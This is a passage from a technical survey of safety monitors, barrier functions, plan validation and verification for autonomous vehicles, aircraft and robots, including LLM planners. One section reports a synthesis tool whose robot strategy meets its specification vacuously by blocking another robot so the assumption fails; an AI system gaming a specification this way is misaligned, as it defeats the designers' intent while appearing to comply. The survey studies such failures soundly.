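The safe set S also limits what the vehicle can do, and a weaker backup makes S smaller because it can rescue the vehicle from fewer states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using several trusted backups and constructing the safe set at runtime to suit current conditions. In tests with a main controller trained to imitate examples, the design stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. *The Use of the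 Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which covers two applications with learned components, notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each application.

### A barrier function for braking

For a car that has to stop, S can be the invariant from the dusk example, in which the gap always covers the stopping distance. Let d be the distance to the point where the car must have stopped (3 metres short of the pedestrian), v its speed and a its maximum braking rate. Then

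B = d − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. Suppose it brakes at some rate u between 0 and a. Each second, d shrinks by v and the stopping distance v²/(2a) shrinks by v·u/a, so B changes at the rate

−v + v·u/a = −v(1 − u/a)

Under full braking, u equals a, so the rate is zero and B stays constant. Under any weaker braking, B falls. Braking cannot increase B while the car is moving forward, so once B is negative the car will overshoot. A filter must therefore intervene before B reaches zero. A function that marks the edge of a safe set and is used to limit how the system approaches that edge is called a control barrier function.

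A Simplex monitor would leave the controller alone until the last moment and then brake fully. A barrier filter can act more gradually by limiting how fast B may fall. One common rule is that B may not fall faster than k·B per second, where engineers choose the constant k. Combined with the formula above, this requires

u ≥ a(1 − k·B/v)

At 15 m/s, with a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s² and k = 1, the filter requires no braking while B is above 15 metres, at least 2 m/s² when B is 10 metres, and at least 4 m/s² when B is 5 metres. If the controller already brakes that hard, the filter changes nothing. With k = 3, the filter requires no braking until B falls to 5 metres, but then brakes more abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues expect gradual filters to avoid chatter, the rapid switching between two controllers that can wear out brakes and unsettle passengers. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as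 a drawback of filters, so whether a filter avoids it may depend on the design.

So far the filter has perfect information and instant brakes. If the distance reading may be too high by up to e metres, and the brakes respond after a delay of τ seconds, the filter has to use a smaller quantity:

B = d − e − v·τ − v²/(2a)

These margins limit the car's speed. If the car can confirm only that the next 30 metres are clear, it has to drive slowly enough to stop within them.

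| What the filter allows for | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Perfect sensing, instant braking at 6 m/s² | 68 km/h |
| A distance error of 2 metres | 66 km/h |
| The same error and a half-second delay | 56 km/h |
| The same error and delay, on a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s² | 47 km/h |

The filter must assume the road is wet whenever it might be, so poor knowledge of the road surface can restrict the controller more than a poor distance sensor does.

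### A published distance rule

The untrusted controller might also accelerate during the delay. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, allowed for this in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules they published in 2017. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

v_r·ρ + ½·c·ρ² + (v_r + c·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2m)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to c during that time and must then brake at b or more. The front car may brake at up to m. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to start braking within its response time.

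Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of half a second and c = 2 m/s². If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s² and the front car could brake at 8, the safe gap is 40.4 metres. If both brake at 6, it is 13.7 metres, so changing only the braking assumptions makes the gap about three times as long in the first case. The formula doesn't cover a front car that hits a concrete barrier, because the barrier stops it faster than any brakes could.

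### Fighter aircraft that avoid the ground

The best record of run-time assurance in use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, where the untrusted controller is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call the system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

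The system has one backup manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now and compares that path with a digital terrain map, rather than storing a formula for the safe set. When the predicted path would come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

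Engineers chose the backup's timing by experiment. Pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded from this that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could work. According to Air Force Magazine, they designed the backup to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. An attentive pilot would have pulled up by then, but the backup can still prevent a crash.

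Six earlier systems on the F-16 had only warned the pilot, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings are no use to an unconscious pilot, and many came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s saved by a simpler version that uses a preset altitude instead of the terrain map. These saves are good evidence that the method works outside the laboratory. But a list of saves doesn't include needless recoveries or crashes the system failed to prevent,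 so it can't show how often either happens.

### A gradual filter in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It blends two commands:

(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and finds h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It sets λ to e^(−βh), where the constant β determines how early the filter begins to act. λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, so the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 when the margin is gone, giving the backup full control.

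In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the filter limited the command and used too simple a model of the aircraft's response. Singletary and colleagues still count every test as a success. Strictly speaking, the premise about the physical model failed, with minor consequences.

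When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. The filter also began to act relatively far from the floor. A more aggressive blend would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot. All 14 tests succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 19% per test. The theorem applies equally to a neural network in the pilot's place, but a human flew every test.

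### When the monitor shares the controller's sensors

If the monitor gets its distances from the same perception module as the controller, its distances will have the same errors. In the dusk example, a filter without a margin would brake too late, just as the controller did. If the module misses the pedestrian altogether, the monitor has no d to put into the formula.

Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because terrain, unlike pedestrians, stays in place and can be mapped in advance. The aircraft carries a terrain map, so the system needs only the aircraft's position and motion, which it gets from satellite and inertial navigation. If a subsystem it relies on has failed, Auto GCAS doesn't activate, because with false attitude data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

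Engineers can add a safety margin if they know how large the perception error can be, and perception contracts are an attempt to establish such limits. Engineers can also give the monitor its own perception system. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to the perception layer, on the principle that different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer faults. A separate detector can also have an easier task if it only has to report that something solid is in the way, because engineers don't need to specify what a pedestrian looks like. However, it may mistake spray or steam for something solid and make the car brake unnecessarily.

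### When there is nowhere safe to stop

A car on an empty street can brake and stay put, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup can instead end in a safe repeating path, such as a circle for an aeroplane or an orbit for a spacecraft. The aeroplane's circle is safe only until the fuel runs low, so it delays the problem without solving it.

Full braking is a less safe backup in a motorway lane. The stopped car won't hit anything ahead, but traffic behind may hit it. A better backup would steer to the hard shoulder, which requires finding a gap, predicting other vehicles' movements and changing lanes. This backup is much harder to verify than full braking.

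Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to use a complicated backup without trusting it. The backup only proposes escape paths, and the monitor checks each one. The car keeps the last path that passed and continues its journey only while the backup can produce a new one that passes. Otherwise, it follows the stored path to the shoulder. This works well for fixed obstacles. On a motorway, another driver may move into the path after the monitor has checked it, so the guarantee needs an assumption about what other drivers will do.

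There may also be no simple backup when several dangers arise at once. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace, NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture deals with the more critical danger first. The aircraft may then enter the forbidden airspace while it climbs to avoid the ground.

The right response can be unclear even after the monitor correctly detects a problem. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have become weaker than required. It could brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions, or stop altogether. A monitor alone can't choose among these options, and engineers have to verify the choice too.

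### When the backup acts needlessly

A false alarm can cause an accident. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 30 metres. If the filter releases the brakes after one second and the driver behind slows to match, the gap shrinks by only 9 metres. Releasing the brakes promptly makes false alarms much less dangerous, but it is a mistake if the obstacle is real and the sensor has only briefly lost sight of it.

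False alarms also reduce users' trust in the system. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", and the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling.

The same idea can perform very differently on another kind of flight. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* examined a NASA version of the technology, which had a protection rate of 98.5% in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. The study then replayed over 3,000 hours of recorded flights to see when the system would have activated. In more than 30% of the roughly 8,000 flights, it would have activated when it wasn't needed, especially around airports, where aircraft descend towards the ground on purpose.

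Cars also have some margin between where a driver normally starts braking and the last point at which the car can still stop in time. A driver who brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s begins 37.5 metres before the stopping point, while full braking at 6 m/s² can wait until 18.75 metres. The margin is therefore 18.75 metres, or 1.25 seconds of travel at 15 m/s, and a filter that allows for a half-second delay and a 2-metre error uses about half of it. In dense traffic the margin can disappear. Many drivers follow about one second behind the car in front, but the cautious settings in the distance rule above require two seconds. A filter with those settings would brake repeatedly in ordinary traffic, while one with looser settings would not be safe if the car in front braked as hard as it could.

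### When the goal is wrong

A collision filter doesn't stop a vehicle from heading for the wrong place. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground but doesn't check whether its pilot is attacking the right target. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly check for collisions, drivable road and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. They don't check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, for example by reaching its checkpoints within the remaining budget and without entering restricted areas. A delivery robot could avoid every pedestrian and still use so much battery on a detour that it can't get home.

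One reply is to add monitors at higher levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone design with four monitors, which check the aircraft's stability, guidance commands, waypoints and task assignments. A battery limit is easy to add because engineers can write it as a number. It is harder to check that a delivery goes to the person who ordered it, because the monitor would need its own way to identify that person.

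## How can a plan be checked if it did not exist when the system was tested?

A collision filter can keep a delivery robot from hitting anyone without information about the robot's destination. But getting the parcel to the right office depends on the robot's plan, which it makes only when it receives the order, after engineers have finished testing. Engineers can still have the robot check each new plan before carrying it out. They can also prove properties of the program that chooses the robot's actions, or compute a response to every possible event, before the robot goes into service. These methods suit planners built from explicit symbols and rules, because a checking program can read them. A language model used as a planner contains no such rules, but a program can still check the plans it writes.

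### States, actions and goals

A symbolic planner describes the world with facts that are true or false. A state specifies which facts are true. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one that meets the goal.

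Suppose a one-armed robot has to take a parcel from a mail room, through a hall, to an office with a closed door. Engineers could describe this with seven facts. Three give the robot's place (mail room, hall or office), three give the parcel's (mail room, robot's arm or office), and one records whether the door is open. The robot has five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
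| Pick up the parcel | Robot and parcel are in the mail room | The parcel is in the robot's arm |
| Open the door | Robot is in the hall with its arm empty | The door is open |
| Move between mail room and hall | Robot is in one of them | Robot is in the other |
| Move between hall and office | Robot is in one of them and the door is open | Robot is in the other |
| Put down the parcel | Robot is in the office with the parcel in its arm | The parcel is in the office |

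The robot and the parcel both start in the mail room. If the robot picks up the parcel straight away, it will arrive at the closed door with its arm full. The shortest plan that works has seven steps: go to the hall, open the door, go back, pick up the parcel, go to the hall, go to the office, and put the parcel down.

The checking program goes through this plan once. It starts from the initial facts, and for each action it tests the preconditions and then applies the effects. At the end it tests whether the parcel is in the office. For a plan of a hundred steps, it checks a hundred actions, however many other plans the robot could have made.

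Checking every plan the robot might make is far more work. If the robot has 15 choices at each of ten steps, there are 15^10, or about 5.8 × 10^11, possible sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need almost a week, and an eleventh step would raise that to about 100 days. Model checkers save work by exploring states instead of sequences, since many sequences lead to the same state. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, states, which is manageable, but each additional fact doubles the number, and 60 facts give more than 10^18.

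The parcel example is small enough to check by hand. Its seven facts have 128 combinations, but only 13 can arise from the starting state. In two of the 13, the robot is holding the parcel while the door is closed. The robot can put the parcel down only in the office, so no plan can reach the goal from these two states. Checking the seven-step plan would not reveal this problem, because that plan never leads to either state.

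### Validating each plan before it runs

Researchers usually write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Planning competitions gave them a practical reason to automate checking. *PDDL2.1* (2011) reports that the 2002 competition produced about 5,000 plans. The standard checker, VAL, is still in use. It tries to execute the plan in the PDDL model and then compares the final state with the goal, according to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025).

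The planning system in *SCOPE* (2026) uses a validator of this kind and passes its error report back to the planner. The report lists the number of the failed step, the missing preconditions and the unmet parts of the goal. For a robot that picks up the parcel first, it would list step 3 as the failed step, an empty arm as the missing precondition, and having the parcel in the office as the unmet part of the goal.

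A plan that passes the check will reach its goal as long as the world starts in the described state and every action has exactly the described effects. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works. Similarly, in the sorting example behind the Simplex architecture, one pass through a list is enough to check the output of an unverified program.

Quantities such as time and battery charge are harder to check because computers store most numbers with limited precision. Validators therefore have to accept numerical conditions that hold within a small tolerance. A plan that uses all of the battery's charge might pass or fail depending on that tolerance, so a cautious engineer would require some charge to be left over.

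The validator may also contain mistakes. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) points out that VAL is hard to inspect for bugs because it is a C++ program with rather complicated rules for timed actions. The paper instead gives a short mathematical definition of a valid plan and uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, to prove that its own validator matches the definition.

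A planner's report that no plan exists is much harder to check than a plan. A plan can be checked directly, but a proof that there is none may have to rule out an enormous number of possibilities. According to *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), such proofs can be exponentially long in the size of the problem. If the report is wrong, a rescue robot might abandon someone it could have reached. In the paper's method, a verified program translates the planning problem into a form that a fast, unverified model checker can search. A verified checker then examines the evidence that the search produces.

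Validation also covers only what engineers put into the model. If the model leaves out the fire exit, a plan that parks a trolley in front of it for ten minutes still counts as valid. If a plan fails the check, the robot has no plan to follow, so it needs something safe to do while it looks for another.

### Verifying the program that chooses

A robot needs a new plan for each order, but the rules it uses to decide what to do can stay the same, so engineers can verify those rules before the robot goes into service. Programmers often write the rules as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) describes. The agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its goals, and its intentions are its commitments to pursue them. In BDI programming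 languages, a "plan" is usually a list of steps that a programmer wrote in advance, with a condition for when to use it.

In a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, Dennis gives the example of an agent with two recipes: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The two beliefs can combine in four ways, so a model checker has only four cases to explore. If the programmer has given path-following the higher priority, the agent will drive on when it believes there is both a path and an obstacle. Dennis reports that the method typically finds mistakes of this kind, where several things happen at once.

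The tool Dennis uses, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's own program through every case instead of analysing a separate model of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes agents of this kind partly because AJPF can check the code they will run. Checking happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down. Engineers can also translate the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without mathematical training can judge whether the right properties were verified.

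Model checking can also help with behaviours that users add later. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a domestic robot, Care-O-bot, whose users can build new behaviours from existing ones through an interface. Researchers who had model-checked the robot's decisions also provided support for verifying these new behaviours.

### What the agent does and why

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verified properties that mention an agent's beliefs and intentions as well as its actions. They proved that a cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car ahead. An agent that accelerated at the same moments without this belief would break the property, even if the gap was safe every time.

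Checking an agent's intentions is useful when the agent doesn't control the outcome. In a simulated earthquake, one robot searches for a buried person and another lifts the rubble. The researchers couldn't prove that the lifter will free the person, because its sensors might never report that the rubble is clear. They did prove that if the lifter believes a person is at some position, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free.

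To reach conclusions about the world, they add assumptions. On a grid of nine squares, they proved that a searching robot that never believes it has seen a person will eventually believe it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still, the robot will therefore find the person. This conclusion doesn't hold if the person can move, because the person and the robot could keep missing each other.

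Their satellite example shows how a proof about an agent can treat a plan that doesn't exist yet. The agent requests a route to its place in a formation from a separate module, then orders the satellite to follow it. The agent never examines the route's contents, so the researchers used the placeholder "plan" for all possible routes. They proved that the agent will eventually believe it is holding its position, assuming that the module always delivers a route and that following it always works. Both assumptions are about a plan that nobody could test. A validator could provide some of the missing evidence by checking each route when it arrives.

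Model checking also found mistakes in this program that simulation and tests on laboratory hardware had missed. These mistakes involved rapid changes, such as a report of a broken thruster arriving after the agent had aborted the manoeuvre. But the check became slow as the number of possible inputs grew. Without thruster failures, it explored 33 states in 10 seconds on a laptop. When any of three thrusters could fail, checking one property required exploring 16,609 states and took almost 79 minutes.

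Fisher responds to this problem by keeping the verified agent as small as possible. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, he said that rules stay fairly easy to understand as their number grows, but the proof methods don't scale as well. He would leave planning to separate modules and have the agent only choose between the plans they produce. This makes the proof feasible but leaves more of the system outside it, so the agent will still choose a bad plan if the modules produce only bad ones.

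Engineers can also shorten a proof by assuming that some inputs never occur. Without such assumptions, one property of a cruise-control agent took 4,906 states and about 32 minutes to prove. Dennis's team then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which cut the proof to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes. A real driver may break either assumption, so the team turned them into a monitor that runs in the car. In a simulated motorway drive where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor correctly detected a broken assumption. The proof no longer applies once this happens, so the car needs a safe response.

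### Sensors that are right 98% of the time

Assumptions such as "the sensors work correctly" are too strong for most real machines. Dennis and colleagues therefore proposed proving theorems that include probabilities. For example, for a machine whose sensors and actions each have a 2% failure rate, they might prove a 97% probability that the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. This was a goal for further work, and they had not proved a theorem with those figures.

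If each reading and each action is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, one reading and one action both go right 96% of the time. To reach the 97% such a theorem would demand, the agent has to recover from about a quarter of the remaining cases. Over ten rounds of sensing and acting, everything goes right only 67% of the time, so the agent would have to recover in about nine of every ten runs that contain an error. The theorem could therefore measure how well the agent's rules cope with faults.

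Because the theorem is about the agent's beliefs, it could still hold for a car that hit pedestrians its sensors had missed. A regulator would want a conclusion about actual collisions, which requires a model of how the agent's beliefs relate to what is on the street.

When Muehlhauser interviewed Fisher, Fisher's group could verify either an agent's beliefs or probabilities, and was still working on combining the two. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes tools that translate agent programs for the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm. PRISM took 1.3 seconds for a model with 98 states. Such tools can do the calculation for small agents, but the 98% figure still has to come from tests of the sensors, and representative data for those tests is hard to find.

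### The deadlock aboard Deep Space 1

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft on a mission to test new technology. Remote Agent accepted goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of the detailed sequences of timed commands that ground controllers usually send. Its planner worked out the tasks, its Executive carried them out, and Livingstone diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

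Two years earlier, a NASA team had used the model checker SPIN on part of the Executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they reduced about 3,000 lines of code by hand to a 500-line model. The modelling took 12 person-weeks, but each run of SPIN took at most 20 seconds. They found five errors, four of which arose when tasks running at the same time interrupted each other in unexpected ways. Remote Agent's programmers thought testing would probably not have found them.

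In one of these errors, a task checked whether anything new had happened and, if not, went to sleep until the next signal. A signal that arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep was lost. The team recommended putting both steps in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

Remote Agent took over the spacecraft on Monday, 17 May. By about seven the next morning, controllers could see that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that two tasks in the Executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the controllers stopped the experiment after it had met about 70% of its objectives.

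The failure was caused by a missing critical section. SPIN had found the same mistake in a different part of the program in 1997. After the failure, the same NASA group showed that model checking could have caught this one too. They received the code on a Friday without being told where the fault was. Some picked out about 700 suspicious lines, others built a model from those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. Several of them recognised the pattern from two years before, which helped.

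The 1997 team had not checked the faulty code because nobody had written it yet. The team was trying out the method and had neither been assigned to verify the whole Executive nor given the resources to do so. Their result was still correct for the code they examined, but it didn't cover later additions. Checking every new piece of code against a list of known error patterns might have given some protection with little effort.

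About 3,000 test runs on Earth had not revealed the fault either, according to a team member McHale quotes in a trade magazine. With 95% confidence, that many successes put the failure rate below 0.1% per run, but only for runs like those on Earth. The deadlock depended on the exact timing of the two tasks, which can change with the computer and the other programs running on it. Model checking explores every possible order of events, including unlikely ones.

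The engineers soon had a repair ready, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. The repaired program had been tested much less than the faulty one, and the managers considered a second deadlock very unlikely during the six-hour run they had planned instead. The unrepaired program ran that Friday and met the remaining objectives.

The plan was not at fault in the deadlock. A validator would have passed it, because tasks in the planner's model end when they should. But a valid plan can still fail if a program does not carry it out correctly.

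### Computing a strategy in advance

Engineers can avoid some programming mistakes through synthesis, in which a computer derives the decision-making program from its specification. They write the specification in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For the delivery robot, the specification might require that every parcel is eventually delivered and that the robot never tries to pass through a closed door.

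A synthesis tool treats the task as a game between the robot and its environment. The environment can make a parcel arrive or shut the door, and the robot responds. The tool searches for a strategy that gives the robot a response to everything the environment might do. A seven-step plan fails if someone shuts the door at the wrong moment, but a strategy includes a response to that event.

No strategy can guarantee delivery if the door can stay shut forever. Engineers therefore add assumptions, such as that a closed door always reopens eventually. The specification then has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". Any strategy the tool finds meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, so nobody has to check the individual plans that result. If no strategy exists, the tool can establish that before anyone builds the robot.

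The drawback is that the search can be slow. For the usual form of temporal logic, the worst-case time grows roughly as 2^(2^n), where n is the length of the specification. If a specification of length 5 took 2^32 steps (about 4 billion), one of length 6 would take 2^64 (about 18 billion billion). Robotics researchers often use a restricted form called GR(1), for which the time grows only with the square of the number of states and transitions, though the number of states still doubles with each new fact.

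Plans, like many other kinds of answer, are often easier to check than to find. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.5 to propose designs for digital circuits, and a model checker either accepted each design or returned an example of its failure. With up to two rounds of correction, this method solved 1,467 of 1,586 competition problems, compared with 1,297 for the best conventional tool. The accepted designs are as trustworthy as the model checker, whatever mistakes the language model makes. The problems concern hardware, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for robots.

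A robot can also search for a very short plan while it drives. Chandler, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, put a small model checker on a wheeled robot with a laser scanner. The checker tests the claim that no safe way out exists, and if the claim is false, the counterexample is a safe route. The model has only 15 states and produces plans of one to three steps, such as turning left twice to leave a dead end. An earlier version, for a simulated car, took about 3 seconds to prepare its model and 20 milliseconds to check it. The new version works in near real time, but so far it handles only stationary obstacles.

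### A valid plan in a wrong model

All these guarantees depend on a description of the world that may be wrong. Suppose the delivery robot has validated its seven-step plan and is returning to the hall with the parcel when a draught blows the office door shut. In the robot's model, doors never close by themselves, so the plan counted as valid even though it will not work.

Remote Agent's planner had similar trouble with its description of the spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues report that the planner's tests assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, while real turns could take more than an hour. The longer turns created demanding situations that formal testing had not covered. Late in the project, most new planner problems were cases in which the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan within its time limit.

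Replanning helps with errors like these. The robot compares what it observes with what the plan predicted, and if they differ, it makes a new plan from its actual state. Remote Agent did this successfully when its operators simulated a fault in the camera's power switch. For serious faults, its design kept the spacecraft idle in a safe configuration until the new plan was ready, which may not be possible for a car in traffic.

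Replanning also requires that a new plan exist. The delivery robot is now in one of the two trap states, with its arm full in front of a closed door, so replanning finds no plan. The engineers could fix this by letting the robot put down and pick up parcels in any room. It could then put the parcel on the floor, open the door, pick the parcel up again and continue. A full check of the model would have exposed the trap, but only a designer who expected doors to close would have known that the robot could end up there even with a valid plan.

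If the symbolic model stays wrong, the new plan may repeat the old mistake. SCOPE therefore simulates each plan after validating it and uses the results to correct both the plan and the model. Robots with synthesised strategies need a similar repair when an assumption fails. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) lets the repair change assumptions about what the robot's skills achieve, but not hard assumptions. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to help with such repairs. Its example of a constraint from outside the user's task is that an object can't be in two places at once.

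A robot can't start replanning if it doesn't detect a problem. During Remote Agent's second run, a message about the ion engine was lost, and the program's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The error happened to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues note that resending the values at regular intervals would have prevented it.

### A valid plan for a wrong goal

A plan can also meet its specification exactly and still be useless. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The first has to keep visiting two opposite corners, and the second is assumed to keep visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the same two middle cells, so the sensible strategy for the first robot is to wait until the second has moved out of the way.

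A standard synthesis tool found a different strategy. The first robot moves into a corner that the second needs to visit and stays there forever. The second can no longer do what the specification assumes, so the "if" part is false and the specification is satisfied even if the first robot never visits its own corners again. Majumdar and colleagues say that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. They add a requirement that the second robot can always still reach its corners, and their algorithm then finds the sensible strategy with computation of the same order as before.

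This repair works because the mistake has a general form, which most badly stated goals lack. The delivery robot's goal is "parcel in the office", which it can achieve by leaving the parcel just inside the door, where someone will trip over it. Engineers could add a rule against that, and another against interrupting meetings, but they have to think of each rule first. Rules also need exceptions, since the robot should interrupt a meeting if the parcel contains a defibrillator and someone in the room has collapsed.

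People expect a human courier to handle all this by behaving reasonably. Leahy and colleagues observe that behaviour a person finds obviously reasonable is very difficult to write down as requirements for a machine. What is reasonable depends on the situation and involves many people besides the user, including bystanders and regulators. They also find less research on what a system should do once the desired behaviour is no longer possible.

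Current tools can make a requirement precise, which at least exposes some disagreements about what it means. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on a robot arm that catches space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that gives sentences in restricted English an exact meaning, including timing. They checked the requirements with the program verifier Dafny and used ROSMonitoring to watch for violations at runtime. Tests on real equipment still revealed gaps, because hardware limits interfered with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. People have to decide whether a precise requirement is the right one, a task known as validation.

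Replanning doesn't correct a badly stated goal, because it starts only when the robot observes something its plan did not predict. A robot that has left the parcel in the doorway observes that it has succeeded. If someone then moves the parcel into the hall because it was in the way, a robot that is still pursuing the goal will make a new, valid plan to put it back.

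## What changes when a learned model does the planning, or does everything?

Language models can now replace a symbolic planner. Some newer systems go further and use one network to turn camera images directly into motion, so they may never produce a plan or a list of objects that anyone could check.

### Language models as planners

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests planning with a prompt that contains a PDDL description of the possible actions, a second description of the starting state and the goal, and an instruction to print one action per line and nothing else. For the delivery robot, the prompt would list the five actions with their preconditions and effects. A correct answer would be the seven-step plan that opens the door before picking up the parcel.

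Older language models did badly on such tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) presents 360 new tasks in the style of a planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks to stack. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every name with a random string, so that an action's name, such as "drive", no longer hinted at what it did. The conventional planner uses far less computation, since it runs on a single processor core and typically finishes within seconds.

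The newest models make even fewer mistakes on some puzzles. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models for complete solutions to 320 sliding-tile boards, three times each, without letting them use tools or see the result of any move. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached the goal in all 960 attempts. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 158, of which 16 contained an illegal move and 142 were legal plans that did not reach the goal.

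The models were asked for the shortest solution but usually did not find it. Astra did so in 26.7% of attempts, Fable 5 in 24.0% and Opus 5.5 in 10.1%. On boards that needed 40 moves, Astra's plans were typically about 60% longer than necessary, and a robot following them would use extra time and battery charge. The boards were also easier than they might have been, because each had a solution in which no tile moves away from its target.

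A model with a perfect score on 320 boards could still fail on up to 0.9% of similar ones, so an external checker is still worthwhile. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the validator VAL and discarded the invalid ones. A robot's software could instead add VAL's error report to the next prompt. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes this kind of report. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the tasks at the first attempt. If its failures were random, two more attempts would raise this to about 97%, but the failures are probably concentrated in the hardest tasks, so retries would help less.

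To avoid traps such as the closed office door, a planner also has to know which states still allow the robot to reach its goal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that using larger models and longer reasoning improved accuracy in checking single steps but hardly helped with questions about what is reachable. They tested open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the largest models may do better.

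### From a plan to a moving arm

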